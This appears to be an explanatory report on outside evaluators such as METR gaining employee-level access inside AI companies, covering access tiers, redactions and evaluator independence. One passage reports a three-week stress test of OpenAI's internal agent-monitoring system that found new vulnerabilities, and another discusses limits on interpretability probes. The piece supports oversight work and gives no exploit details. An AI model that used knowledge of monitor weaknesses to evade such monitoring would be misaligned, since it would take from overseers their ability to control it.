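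Outside evaluators had some access to AI companies before September 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought. METR could also publish criticism. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research and development in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected, among other things, to the small sample in a staff survey that Anthropic had used as evidence.

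UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and OpenAI promised to do something similar. These "embedded evaluators" would observe training, speak to staff and examine how a company builds and deploys its models. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* stresses that the arrangements are voluntary and that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders can see and publish.

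Anthropic's first choice of evaluator, the consulting company Accenture, shows why independence is hard to secure. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly and already had a joint business group with Accenture. In an open letter, evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

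The arrangement with METR gives the evaluator more freedom. On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries a Reuters report, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers.

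Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, and METR has the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without approval, subject to redactions. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and needs approval to publish its review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Reuters also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, although Anthropic later became more open in negotiations.

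METR has since reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, publishing the reviews on October 20 and November 5. It also reported on October 22 that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's internal system for monitoring agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. Testing the monitor itself is more informative than reviewing a company's description of it.

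METR's access still excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. The lack of architecture details could hinder interpretability work, because fitting a probe requires knowing which layers a model has and how activations pass between them. Customer data matter too, because a probe that works in tests may raise many more false alarms in real conversations.

NDTV's report doesn't mention whether METR can read activations, rerun outputs or install its own sensors. METR works on computers supplied by Anthropic, so it depends on Anthropic's systems for its evidence, much as it depended on OpenAI's data in the Hugging Face investigation. If Anthropic allowed it, METR could reduce that dependence by choosing logged outputs at random and rerunning them on the stored weights.
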